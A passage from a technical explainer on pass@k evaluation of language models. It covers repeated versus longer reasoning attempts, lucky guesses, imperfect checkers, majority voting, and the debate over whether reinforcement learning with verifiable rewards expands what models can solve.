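The same token budget allows many short attempts or fewer long ones. If a short attempt succeeds 10% of the time, one attempt twice as long has to succeed more than 19% of the time to be better than two independent short ones. When the success rate is small, doubling the length has to roughly double it. If the token limit cuts off every short attempt, only longer attempts can help.

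Results vary by benchmark. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) compares a single attempt with extended reasoning to eight attempts without it, using public tests to pick one of the eight programs. On the programming benchmark MBPP+, the eight attempts came within 0.2 percentage points of the reasoning attempt and used less than half the time and energy. On HumanEval+, the reasoning attempt was 1.3 points more accurate and 1.64 times faster, and it used less energy.

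A model can also extend an attempt by continuing from its previous answers and revising them. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) reports that this beat independent attempts in 43 of 45 comparisons at equal compute. The largest gap was on the 2025 AIME, a 30-problem competition, where Qwen3-235B got 76.7% with six successive attempts and 30.0% with six independent ones. In *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) found that independent attempts did better for several model families, including Gemini 2.5. They ruled out the method of combining answers and the longer context as the main causes, which leaves their third hypothesis, that a model explores less when it can see its earlier answers.

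These comparisons do not settle which approach has the higher pass@k. *The Sequential Edge* selects one final answer by vote, which can discard a correct answer that appeared only once.

Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science*, provide figures for both longer and repeated attempts on the same tasks. Their benchmark, LCS-Bench, asks models to translate 327 definitions, theorems and examples from a logic textbook into Lean. They ran each model three times with extended reasoning and three times without it:

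| Model | One short attempt | Three short attempts | One reasoning attempt | Three reasoning attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.4% | 18.0% | 16.3% | 19.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.0% | 18.0% | 17.9% | 21.7% |
| GLM-5 | 13.9% | 16.8% | 14.1% | 17.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 9.0% | 14.1% | 10.7% | 15.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 10.3% | 15.9% | 17.6% | 23.9% |

For four of these five models, three short attempts solved at least as many problems as one reasoning attempt, though the two were practically equal for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The fifth model, GLM-5.2, did better with reasoning. Feng and colleagues did not match the two approaches on cost, and the three-attempt results apply only if a checker picks out the successful attempt.

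Failed reasoning attempts on LCS-Bench used substantially more tokens than successful ones. Feng and colleagues conclude that more computation alone will not solve the benchmark. The comparison does not establish this, because harder items probably lead to both longer reasoning and more failures. For most of the models, the reasoning and answer also shared a limit of 32,768 tokens, so a very long chain of thought could cause a failure. Still, the comparison is evidence against the idea that these models fail because they stop reasoning too early.

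Ten of the models also worked as agents that could compile and correct their code. Across three agent runs and three reasoning runs per model, the ten together left 207 of the 327 items unsolved. For some of these items, a model may have produced a correct translation that the checker rejected, since it accepts only versions it can match to the reference.

### Moving on after a failure

Changing the order of the attempts helps when the goal is to solve as many problems as possible rather than a particular one. Meir and colleagues use a policy called Reset-and-Discard, which cycles through the unsolved problems one attempt at a time.

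The method works because a failure is evidence that a problem is hard. Suppose half the problems in a large collection have a 0.5 chance of being solved on each attempt, and the other half have a 0.01 chance. The first attempt at a random problem succeeds 25.5% of the time. After one failure, the problem is more likely to be a hard one, and the chance that the next attempt succeeds drops to 17%. After five failures the chance is under 3%, so an attempt at a new problem is about ten times as likely to succeed.

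Meir and colleagues derive the average number of attempts per solved problem when the model gives up after a fixed number of failures and there are always new problems to try. It is the sum of the unsolved shares after 0, 1, 2 and so on up to one attempt below the limit, divided by the share solved at the limit. For this collection:

| Attempts before moving on | Average attempts per solved problem |
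|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 6.7 |
| No limit | 51 |

Reset-and-Discard, which moves on to a new problem after every failure, is provably optimal for any distribution of p. Its advantage is greatest when the power-law exponent b is below 1. With b = 0.34, staying with each problem until it is solved takes ten times as many attempts to solve about 2.2 times as many problems. The same increase in attempts solves ten times as many problems with Reset-and-Discard, as long as new problems keep coming.

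In a finite collection, the easy problems run out. After n rounds, the expected share of solved problems is pass@n, so the method does not solve any problem that n ordinary attempts at each would miss. It gets the same result with fewer attempts because it skips solved problems and puts off the hardest ones. The proof assumes a perfect checker. If the checker accepts a wrong answer, the model drops the problem unsolved.

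### Systems whose attempts build on each other

Many of the strongest recent results come from software that calls a model many times, checks its work and uses earlier results in later steps. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI systems on research mathematics, calls such software a harness. In the project's third round, in October 2026, GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven of ten problems for a total of $36. ProofCouncil, a harness that uses the same model, solved nine for $1,888. Thirty experts graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them.

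The ProofCouncil harness cost 52 times as much as Astra, or about $926 for each additional problem solved, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from its design rather than the extra spending. If Astra had a 5% chance per attempt on a problem it missed, 52 independent attempts would have solved it 93% of the time, but someone would then have had to find the correct proof among the 52. ProofCouncil selected its own proof before submitting an answer, so its nine out of ten is a first-attempt score for the whole system. Each system was run only once.

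OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, was a far larger search. In September 2026 the company published a computer-checked proof that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, which solved one of the Millennium Prize problems. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. Agents in a joint search can divide up the work and use each other's partial results, so the whole search counts as one attempt, not 10,000, and one success is little evidence of how often a repeat would work.

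OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes a later release of results from its internal model. Each result took, on average, the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, which is much closer to pass@1 than to a search by thousands of agents. The three-hour average covers only the published results, so the compute per success is higher if we include the problems on which the model made no progress.

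## When does one success in k attempts mean less than it seems?

A checker may accept an attempt that reached the right answer by luck or faulty reasoning, or one whose answer is wrong. Without a checker, there may be no way to tell which of the k attempts to use. This hardly matters on easy problems, where most attempts are correct, but the whole score on a hard problem may depend on a single attempt.

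### Lucky guesses

A random guess on a four-option question is right 25% of the time. The chance that at least one of ten guesses is right is 1 − 0.75^10, or 94%, so a high pass@10 on a four-option test is no evidence of knowledge. Open-ended questions are harder to guess, but random guessing can still succeed at very large k. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses per problem would solve about 64% of the problems.

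Guessing inflates the score most on hard problems. Suppose that on every problem, 1% of a model's attempts are lucky guesses. If the model also solves a problem properly half the time, at least one of 100 attempts is practically certain to succeed even without the guesses. If it solves the problem properly only once in 1,000 attempts, the guesses raise its chance of at least one success in 100 attempts from about 10% to 67%.

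A guessing rate that is harmless for one attempt can make pass@k unreliable. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) rates benchmarks from 0 to 3 by how easily an agent could guess the answers. A rating of 1 means a minimal problem, with guesses succeeding less than about 10% of the time. But at a guessing rate of 9%, the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts is 95%.

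Real models do not guess evenly, which makes their scores harder to interpret. A model that keeps choosing the same wrong option gains nothing from further attempts. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports pass@32 scores from 50% to 85% for small Qwen and Llama models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions normally asked with four options each. If the questions had four options here too, every model did worse than random guessing, which would score 99.99%.

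Their training method raised the pass@32 of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on this benchmark from 61% to 77%. The gain could come from better reasoning or from more varied choices among the options. They warn that a very large k makes flawed reasoning more likely to reach a correct solution by chance. They recommend values between 2 and 32, but even ten attempts are too many for four-option questions.

The best-known test of how far guessing can go in mathematics comes from Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2025), in *Keep Guessing?*. They suspected that the answers in common benchmarks are too predictable. They took the most common answers in the MATH training set and submitted them, in order of frequency, for each of the 128 MATH problems used by Brown and colleagues. This method ignores the question, so every problem gets the same list. They also tried a mixed strategy of ten answers from the model followed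 by the most common answers from the list.

| Source of 1,000 answers per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, sampled 1,000 times | 97% |
| Llama-3-70B, sampled 10 times, then the 990 most common answers | 91% |
| The 1,000 most common answers | 73% |

Pythia-160M solved 57% of the problems with 10,000 attempts, but this means less than it seems because a list of 1,000 common answers solves 73% of them. All eight Pythia models did worse than the list.

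Yona and colleagues also tested Gemma 2 and Gemini models on 128 factual questions about people, places and other entities. With enough attempts, the list did better than the models' own answers, and the mixed strategy did better than both. Some types of question have few possible answers, so the list soon covers most of them.

One correction for guessing rescales the score so that the list of guesses gets 0 and a perfect result gets 1. Llama-3-70B scores 97% and the list scores 73%, so the model's corrected score is (97 − 73)/(100 − 73) = 0.89. The Pythia models fall below zero because they score lower than the list.

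Yona and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit of repeated sampling comes from the first few samples. The figures for Llama-3-70B only partly support this. The mixed strategy left 9% of the problems unsolved and full sampling left 3%, so the other 990 samples found correct answers that the list lacked. The list is also a demanding baseline because it never repeats an answer, whereas a model often does. A correct answer's presence on the list does not show that the model guessed it. The baseline measures how high a score is possible without understanding the problems.

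One remedy is to make guessing harder. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) pools the options of several multiple-choice questions. With five four-option questions, the model chooses each answer from 20 options, so a random guess is right 5% of the time instead of 25%. Ten guesses have a 40% chance of including the right answer, down from 94%.

Another remedy is to require repeated success, as in *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025). Guessing ten times among five options gives an 89% chance of being right at least once, a 0.6% chance of being right six times or more, and about a one-in-ten-million chance of being right every time. This works well for checking whether a model reliably knows something, but it does not help with rare successes, because a model that correctly works out a hard problem in one attempt out of ten would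 also fail the test. For hard problems, it is better to ask for answers that are nearly impossible to guess, as FrontierMath does.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

An answer key covers only the final answer, so one success in k attempts does not show that the reasoning was correct. Yet researchers often take it as evidence that the model can reason its way to the answer. Le and colleagues, for example, describe pass@k in *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* as a direct test of whether a correct reasoning path exists anywhere among the responses the model could produce.

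Yona and colleagues read ten Pythia-12B solutions that reached the right answer to MATH problems, and in nine of them the reasoning was wrong. In one problem, two cyclists ride towards each other from 13 miles apart, and the question is how far the second one rides. The model wrote without justification that the first had ridden 10 miles, then wrote 10 = 4x and gave x = 5. The equation gives x = 2.5, but 5 happens to be the correct answer.

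When stronger models get easier problems right, their reasoning is sound much more often. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions by Llama-3-8B-Instruct to GSM8K problems, all with answers that matched the key, and judged the reasoning sound in 96. On problems that the model solved more than 75% of the time, all 30 solutions were sound. On those it solved at most 10% of the time, 11 of 15 were sound, one was not, and the other three were for a problem with a wrong answer key. A rare success can therefore come from sound reasoning, but how often it does depends on the model and the benchmark.

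*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a stricter measure, chain-of-thought pass@k (CoT-Pass@K), as part of a debate about what RLVR teaches a model. An attempt counts as a success only if both its reasoning and its final answer are correct. The measure uses the standard pass@k estimator, with c counting only these attempts. For example, if two of eight attempts have the right answer but only one of them has sound reasoning, pass@4 is 0.786 and CoT-Pass@4 is 0.5.

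Experts would need far too long to read so many solutions, so Wen and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, check each one three times for errors in calculation, logic or concepts and for missing steps. They then calculated the score under three rules, which accepted a solution if it passed at least one check, at least two or all three.

One study compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which other researchers had trained from it using RLVR. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained one as k grew, and in some cases overtook it. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 for every k up to 1,024.

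The result held on only some of the five benchmarks. On MATH-500 and AMC23, the base model solved most problems with sound reasoning within a few attempts, so the trained model had little room to improve on it. On Minerva, which contains many physics problems, the trained model showed no improvement.

An attempt can reach the right answer without solving the problem, as one of the base model's solutions did. In an AIME 2024 problem, each corner of an octagon is coloured red or blue at random, and the task is to find the probability that some rotation moves every blue corner to a position that was red. The model counted the suitable colourings with 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 blue corners as 1, 8, 20, 40 and 46, which gives 115 out of 256. The true counts are 1, 8, 28, 56 and 22, which also add up to 115. The errors in the three wrong counts cancel exactly, which suggests that the model had seen the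 answer during training. It could not have seen the answers to AIME 2025, which took place after its training data ended, and the gap between the two models was widest on that exam.

The main objection to the method is that the judge also makes mistakes. Wen and colleagues acknowledge this and found that it sometimes gave a different verdict when it checked the same solution again. If it wrongly accepts a flawed solution 10% of the time, and its errors are independent, all three checks will accept that solution only 0.1% of the time. But a flaw subtle enough to escape one check will probably escape the others too, so the true rate is likely higher.

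CoT-Pass@K also needs only one success in k attempts, so the chance of at least one wrong acceptance grows with k, as it does with any other checker. Suppose 1,024 attempts at a hard problem include 40 with the right answer but flawed reasoning. If the judge accepts 2% of such solutions, it has a 55% chance of accepting at least one of the 40. If the base model produces more of these solutions, as Wen and colleagues believe, the judge's mistakes would help it most. They would therefore narrow the gap on AIME and could not have created it.

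Wrong rejections are a more serious concern. The judge's instructions count missing steps and incomplete justification as errors. A base model may write a short, valid solution that skips steps, while RLVR often teaches a model to write everything out. If the judge rejects correct but brief solutions, part of the measured gap comes from how the two models write. The most lenient rule, which accepts a solution if at least one of three checks is favourable, reduces this risk but does not remove it.

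Wen and colleagues examined difficult cases by hand and report that at least one of the three rules always gave the right verdict. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because whenever the judge's three checks disagree, the strictest rule rejects the solution and the most lenient one accepts it, so one of them has to be right. The inspection therefore shows only that the judge was right when all three checks agreed. The evidence would be much stronger if experts graded an independent sample of solutions from both models without knowing which model wrote each one.

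Flawed reasoning also occurs on easy problems. Wen and colleagues repeated the RLVR training and found that, after 180 steps, the model correctly answered most of the easier training questions nearly every time, though the judge still found errors in many of those solutions. An easy problem deserves to count as solved because some of the other attempts are usually sound, whereas on a hard problem the flawed solution may be the only one with the right answer.

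### Checkers that accept wrong answers

If a checker accepts every correct answer and a fraction f of the wrong ones, it accepts a correct attempt with probability p and a wrong one with probability f × (1 − p). The share of accepted answers that are correct is therefore

p / (p + f × (1 − p)).

If a checker accepts every correct answer and 2% of wrong ones (f = 0.02), then 98% of the answers it accepts are correct on a problem the model solves in half its attempts (p = 0.5). On a problem the model solves in 1% of its attempts (p = 0.01), only 34% are correct. The checker is equally strict in both cases, but the model produces many more wrong answers and few correct ones on the hard problem.

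| p | Accepted answers that are correct | True pass@100 | Measured pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 34% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.001 | 5% | 10% | 88% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 87% |

With 100 attempts per problem, this checker can hardly distinguish a problem the model solves once in 1,000 attempts from one it never solves. A pass@k curve measured with it would approach 100% on any benchmark.

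More attempts do not make an accepted answer more trustworthy. If a system keeps sampling until the checker accepts an answer, the second column gives the chance that the answer is correct, whether it took two attempts or 200. On a benchmark of mixed difficulty, the share of accepted answers that are correct falls as k grows. Suppose that half the problems have p = 0.5, half have p = 0.001, and f is 0.02. With one attempt per problem, 94% of the accepted answers are correct. If the system makes up to 100 attempts per problem and keeps the first accepted answer, only 54% are correct, because nearly all the additional acceptances come from the hard half.

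Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) demonstrated this effect with the programming models of the time in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They used the original tests of two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, as the checker, then ran the accepted programs on the much larger test sets of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ to find out which were correct. They sampled at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task from each model.

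One HumanEval task asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. One model's program converted decimal numbers to whole numbers. It passed the original tests, which contained only whole numbers, but failed a larger set of tests. Other programs that passed the original tests mishandled an empty list or were too slow on long inputs.

Weaker models produced more of these wrongly accepted programs. Stroebl and colleagues then calculated how accurate each model would be if it could sample without limit until a program passed the original tests. Many of the weaker models would still be less accurate than GPT-4o with a single attempt, because more attempts could not raise a model's accuracy above the share of its accepted programs that were correct.

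Researchers also examined how many attempts are worth making when a wrong program does harm. If that harm is four times the benefit of a correct program, submitting an accepted program is worthwhile only if it has more than an 80% chance of being correct. With a checker that accepts 2% of wrong programs, this requires p, the chance that a single attempt is correct, to be above about 0.07. In their data, the best number of attempts at this level of harm was five or fewer for all four models shown, even if computation cost nothing. If the harm was large enough, it was best not to attempt the problem.

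The share of wrong programs among those that passed the tests rose with the number of attempts. Stroebl and colleagues attribute this to most tasks being either very easy or very hard for a given model. Once the model had solved the easy ones, a growing share of the programs that passed was wrong. The increase was steep for Llama-3.1-70B, but Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why it was gradual for the Code Llama and Command models.

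The size of the effect reflects old models, short exercises, and a subset of tasks with poor tests, which produced much of the difference between models. Better tests would shrink the effect. The arithmetic applies to any checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers, but the useful number of attempts depends on how often that happens.

Checkers also reject some correct answers, which lowers the measured pass@k. Brown and colleagues ran the CodeContests tests on programs that the benchmark lists as correct. For 35 of the 122 problems they could check, at least one of these programs failed. Some of the problems allowed several valid outputs but the tests accepted only one, and some tests used inputs that the problem ruled out.

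More attempts can make up for occasional wrong rejections, but less well on hard problems. If the tests randomly reject half of all correct programs, they halve the effective p. With 100 attempts, a problem with p = 0.1 still has a 99% chance of success, but for a problem with p = 0.01, the chance falls from 63% to 39%.

Some tests give different results when run again on the same code. Brown and colleagues found this for 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite. A wrong solution may pass such tests by luck, and 250 attempts give many chances for this to happen. The effect was small here, since they got similar results after removing the affected problems.

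### Choosing an answer without a checker

A user with a mathematics question has no answer key, so a system that makes 100 attempts must choose one answer to return. Two methods are common. Majority voting, also called self-consistency, returns the answer that appears most often. Best-of-n selection uses a second model, called a reward model, to score each of the n attempts and returns the highest-scoring one.

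As the number of attempts grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches the probability that the model gives it, so the vote settles on the model's most probable answer. A correct answer with a probability of 30% will win if the errors are scattered over many different answers, but it will lose if the model gives one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. In the second case, a single attempt is right 30% of the time, a vote among 100 attempts about 11% of the time, and a vote among 1,000 almost never. Yet the 100 attempts are practically certain to include the correct answer.

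Voting does little for hard problems because a correct answer with a probability of 1% can win only if every wrong answer is rarer. Earlier experiments showed that models often repeat the same mistake, so on many hard problems one wrong answer will be far more common than the correct one.

Best-of-n selection can in principle find a rare correct answer, but it needs a very accurate reward model. Suppose every correct attempt scores higher than 99% of the wrong ones. If one attempt out of 100 is correct, it has a 37% chance of scoring highest. If ten out of 1,000 are correct, the chance that one of them scores highest is about 0.005%. More attempts include more wrong answers, so one of those is more likely to get the highest score.

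Brown and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH and compared its coverage with the results of majority voting, best-of-n and a vote weighted by a reward model's scores.

| Attempts per problem | Problems with a correct answer among the attempts | Problems where the selected answer is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 79.8% | 38.7% |
| 10,000 | 95.3% | 39.8% |

Making a hundred times as many attempts raised coverage by 15.5 points but the accuracy of the selected answer, the one a user would get, by only about one point. That accuracy levelled off at around 100 attempts. The reward model used for selection had the best reasoning score of any open model on a standard leaderboard at the time. A newer one might do better, but it would not change the limit on plain voting.

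Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, call this limit the modal ceiling. It is the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is correct. They measured it by having Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model, attempt each of 500 MATH problems 256 times. A single attempt was right 27% of the time. Voting raised accuracy to 45% by about 64 attempts, and further attempts hardly improved it, while coverage reached 88%. So for 43% of the problems, the model produced the correct answer but the vote did not select it.

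The model got more than half its attempts right on only 20% of the problems. Most of the successful votes therefore came from problems it usually got wrong, but where the correct answer was still more common than any single wrong one. Voting can be very useful on problems of medium difficulty.

The gap between coverage and voting is smaller on easier problems. In Brown and colleagues' GSM8K data, coverage reached nearly 100% for both Llama-3 models, while voting levelled off at 87% for the 8B model and 97% for the 70B model. The title of Bay and Yearick's paper refers to individual problems, where more votes can turn an occasional success into a certain failure. In their benchmark averages, voting levelled off without falling noticeably.

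Their second limit, the correlation ceiling, concerns how precisely repeated attempts measure a model's average score. Two attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together because they face the same difficulty. It is like interviewing several people from one household, which tells you less about a city than interviewing the same number of strangers. If ρ (rho) is the correlation between the results of two attempts at the same problem, n attempts are worth only

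n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

attempts at separate problems. As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ. In Brown and colleagues' data ρ is between 0.41 and 0.61, so 10,000 attempts at one problem are worth only about two attempts at separate problems. With ρ = 0.48, four attempts are already worth 1.6. Someone who wants to know how well a model solves problems of a certain kind should spend most of the budget on more problems.

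This ceiling applies to estimates of the average success rate on a wider population of problems. If the aim is to measure a model on one fixed set, the choice of problems adds no uncertainty, and more attempts keep making the estimate more precise. The ceiling also does not limit coverage. When Bay and Yearick compared five separate runs on the same problems, each problem's success rate hardly changed beyond what chance would produce (the remaining correlation was about 0.0007). Attempts at a single problem were therefore effectively independent, as pass@k assumes.

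### When a proof checker is available

A proof checker such as Lean avoids nearly all these difficulties, as long as the formal statement matches the intended problem. It rejects guessed conclusions and flawed arguments, and the system can return whichever proof the checker accepts, so each gain in coverage is a gain in solved problems. Brown and colleagues showed this with MiniF2F-MATH, where Llama-3-8B-Instruct proved more theorems with repeated attempts than GPT-4o did with one attempt per theorem.

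Stroebl and colleagues make the same exception for proof checkers in their own argument. Because a proof checker accepts no wrong proofs, sampling can continue as long as the budget allows without making the accepted results less reliable. If the checker runs out of time on a correct proof, the system can try again.

A single success can be enough on a hard problem. GPT-6 Astra's one accepted proof of Erdős problem 548 settles the conjecture, even though its other two attempts failed.

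## Does reinforcement learning raise a model's ceiling or only its first-try rate?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) usually raises pass@1. In 2025, however, researchers reported that the base model solves more problems than the trained one if both get enough attempts. Pass@k curves became the main evidence in a dispute over whether RLVR only makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find or can also enable it to solve problems the base model could not.

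The evidence comes from small open models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, tested mostly on mathematics. Researchers need to compare each trained model with its base model, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the base models behind their strongest systems. The results below may not hold for those systems.

### The crossover

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained by RLVR. For mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion on six benchmarks, from the school-level GSM8K to AIME 2024. They allowed up to 1,024 attempts per problem. They also tested programming models and models that solve mathematics problems with pictures. The paper received a runner-up award for best paper at NeurIPS 2025.

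The trained models led at k = 1, but the base models caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and then passed them. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. When Yue and colleagues trained a model themselves, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

The researchers tested several simple explanations for the base model's lead. To see if it was only guessing, they read its correct answers to the GSM8K problems that it solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. For 24 of these 25 problems, at least one correct answer was backed by sound reasoning. They also raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as random as the base model's, but the trained model still fell behind. Six reinforcement-learning algorithms gave similar results.

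By contrast, a model trained on solutions written by the stronger DeepSeek-R1, a process called distillation, scored well above its base model at every k.

### From the curves to the conclusion

Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes existing solutions more likely but adds no new ones, so the base model sets an upper bound. Their argument has four premises:

1. A problem is within a model's reach if the model solves it at least once in a large but practical number of attempts.
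2. With that many attempts, the base model solves more problems than the trained model.
3. The base model solves nearly every problem that the trained model solves.
4. The base model assigns a high probability to the solutions that the trained model writes.

Under the first premise, whether a problem is within reach depends on k. If training raises p from 0.001 to 0.5, the problem counts as within reach at k = 10,000 both before and after training, although a user would see the model go from almost always failing to succeeding about half the time.

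The second premise concerns the total number of problems solved, which can fall even when a model learns to solve new ones. For example, a model that gains 20 problems and loses 30 solves fewer overall. Wen and colleagues also dispute this premise, because the trained model in their study stayed ahead of the base model on AIME when they counted only attempts with sound reasoning.

The third premise rules out such gains. To support it, Yue and colleagues compared which problems the base and trained models solved on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, and on a programming benchmark. The base model solved nearly all the problems that the trained model solved.

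For the fourth premise, they measured perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to each token of a text. For a response of T tokens, it is

exp(−(1/T) × the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens).

They used 16 responses from each model to each of two AIME problems. The base model assigned the trained model's responses about the same perplexity as its own more typical responses. This shows that the trained model's writing is not foreign to the base model, but it is weak evidence about p. Perplexity is an average per token, and a 1% difference over 1,000 tokens changes the probability of the whole response by a factor of about 21,000.

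### Problems gained and lost during training

Yue and colleagues left open whether a model trained for longer could overtake its base model. Mingjie Liu and colleagues argue in *ProRL* (2025) that it can, if the training is long and covers varied subjects. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, tested the 1.5-billion-parameter ProRL model on competition mathematics. The model led its base by 11.4 points at k = 1 but trailed by 2.1 points at k = 128. Prolonged training therefore did not prevent a crossover in this test, though the result may not hold in subjects other than mathematics.

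The other reply accepts that the total falls and looks for gains within it. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) starts from the slope of the pass@k formula. A small increase in p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, raises pass@k by k(1 − p)^(k−1) times as much. With k = 256 and p = 1/8, that factor is about 4 × 10⁻¹³. So if a problem yields even one success in a training group of eight attempts, its pass@256 is usually already close to 1. More training on that problem can barely raise its pass@256, but it still changes the model and can make rare solutions to other problems rarer.

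Researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH training set for 20 epochs, or passes through the data. The share of problems it solved in at least seven of its eight training attempts rose from 16% to 64%. Over the last 15 epochs, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks barely rose, from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues also followed 265 test problems that the base model had failed 256 times:

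| Result in 256 new attempts | After epoch 2 | After epoch 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Solved at least once | 70 | 38 |
| Solved at least twice | 27 | 17 |
| Solved at least five times | 3 | 3 |

They take these gains as evidence that RLVR expands what a model can solve. But as with MATH-Beyond, the gains should be compared with a second run of the base model. On the three benchmarks these problems come from, the base model solved 14% to 18% of its remaining problems when attempts increased from 128 to 256. At that rate, another 256 attempts would solve roughly 40 of the 265. The 70 successes after epoch 2 are well above this, so some early gains are probably real, but the 38 after epoch 20 are no more than a rerun would give.

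Over the same 20 epochs, the model lost 152 of the 711 problems that the base model had solved. Around 40 of these losses could be chance, since a rerun of the base model would lose about as many problems as it gained. Most of the losses cannot be chance, and the base model had solved 32 of the lost problems at least five times.

Another experiment trained only on problems where all eight attempts in the current group failed. The usual variant of RLVR learns nothing from such a group, but the variant used here gives every failure a negative score, which makes the sampled wrong solutions less likely. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on both benchmarks shown. Training only on problems with more successes tended to lower pass@256.

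Eight failures are only weak evidence that the base model can't solve a problem. The experiment shows that training can raise coverage if it concentrates on problems the model rarely solves, but it doesn't show that p was zero for any of them.

Their final method gives most weight to problems with few or no successes and ignores those solved in at least half the attempts. On OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems, it raised pass@1 from 28.5% to 37.1% and left pass@256 unchanged at 78.5%, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 to 68.7%. On AIME 2025, it raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more problems out of 30. Each method had only one training run, so the clearest result is that a model can get most of the first-try gain without losing coverage.

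### When is a crossover more than noise?

Both sides assumed that the published curves really cross, and Yang tested this assumption. Separate error bars at each k can't settle the question, because every point on a pass@k curve comes from the same attempts. If the trained model does badly on a few problems by chance, its curve will be too low over a wide range of k, which can look like a steady trend.

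Yang instead subtracts the base model's pass@k from the trained model's on each problem and averages the differences. This gives one curve, which is positive where the trained model leads. To see how much the curve depends on the choice of problems, Yang multiplies each problem's deviation from the average by a random number, using the same number for every k, and averages again. Yang repeats this 4,000 times and uses the variation among the results to set the width of a band around the curve that contains the true curve over the whole range of k with 95% confidence.

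A crossover counts as proven only if the entire band lies above zero at some smaller k, where the trained model leads, and below zero at some larger k, where it trails. A trained model that is worse at every k does not qualify, nor does one whose average falls below zero while part of the band stays above it.

Yang applied this to nine public RLVR models, using 1,000 mathematics problems and ordinary limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens. Yue and colleagues had tested four of these models. The curves for all four crossed the base model's at values of k between 25 and 74, but only the crossover for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model met the criterion. That model's band fell below zero only from k = 114, and by less than 0.1 percentage points.

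None of the nine tests was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. The correction is needed because nine independent tests, each with a 5% false-positive rate, have a 37% chance of producing at least one false positive.

A crossover may be real even if it has not been proven. Yang estimates that, at the 16,000-token limit, the test had only a 21% chance of detecting a loss as large as the one ProRL seemed to have. For all three Qwen models from Yue and colleagues' study, the base model was 1.7 to 2.5 points ahead at k = 128. Because these losses are in the same direction, they are some evidence of a crossover, though none is conclusive on its own. Yang also used a different mix of problems and at most 128 attempts for these models, so the 9-point gap on Minerva has not been tested with this method.

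### How token limits create and hide crossovers

Base models often write longer or less orderly solutions than trained ones, so a token limit cuts off more of their attempts. Yang ran DeepScaleR, a trained model with 1.5 billion parameters, and its base on the same 1,000 problems with three limits:

| Token limit | Base attempts cut off | Trained attempts cut off | Lead of trained model at k = 1 | Lead at the largest k | Crossover |
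|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | 19.1 points | 0.5 (k = 64) | none |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | 8.3 points | −1.1 (k = 256) | visible, not proven |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | 7.6 points | −1.5 (k = 64) | proven |

Raising the token limit above 8,000 for both models eliminated more than half of the RL-trained model's first-try lead. The lower limit had also hidden the crossover by reducing the base model's pass@k at large k.

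A token limit can also have the opposite effect, lowering trained models' scores below their base model's. On short programming exercises with a limit of 8,000 tokens, DeepScaleR and ProRL had a higher pass@1 than their base model and no proven loss at any k. A limit of 2,000 tokens cut off 61% to 82% of the trained models' attempts but only half of the base model's, and both trained models scored below the base model at every k up to 64.

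Yang next assembled 1,060 competition problems, none of them in DeepScaleR's training data, and gave four trained models and their bases 128 attempts at each, with a limit of about 32,000 tokens:

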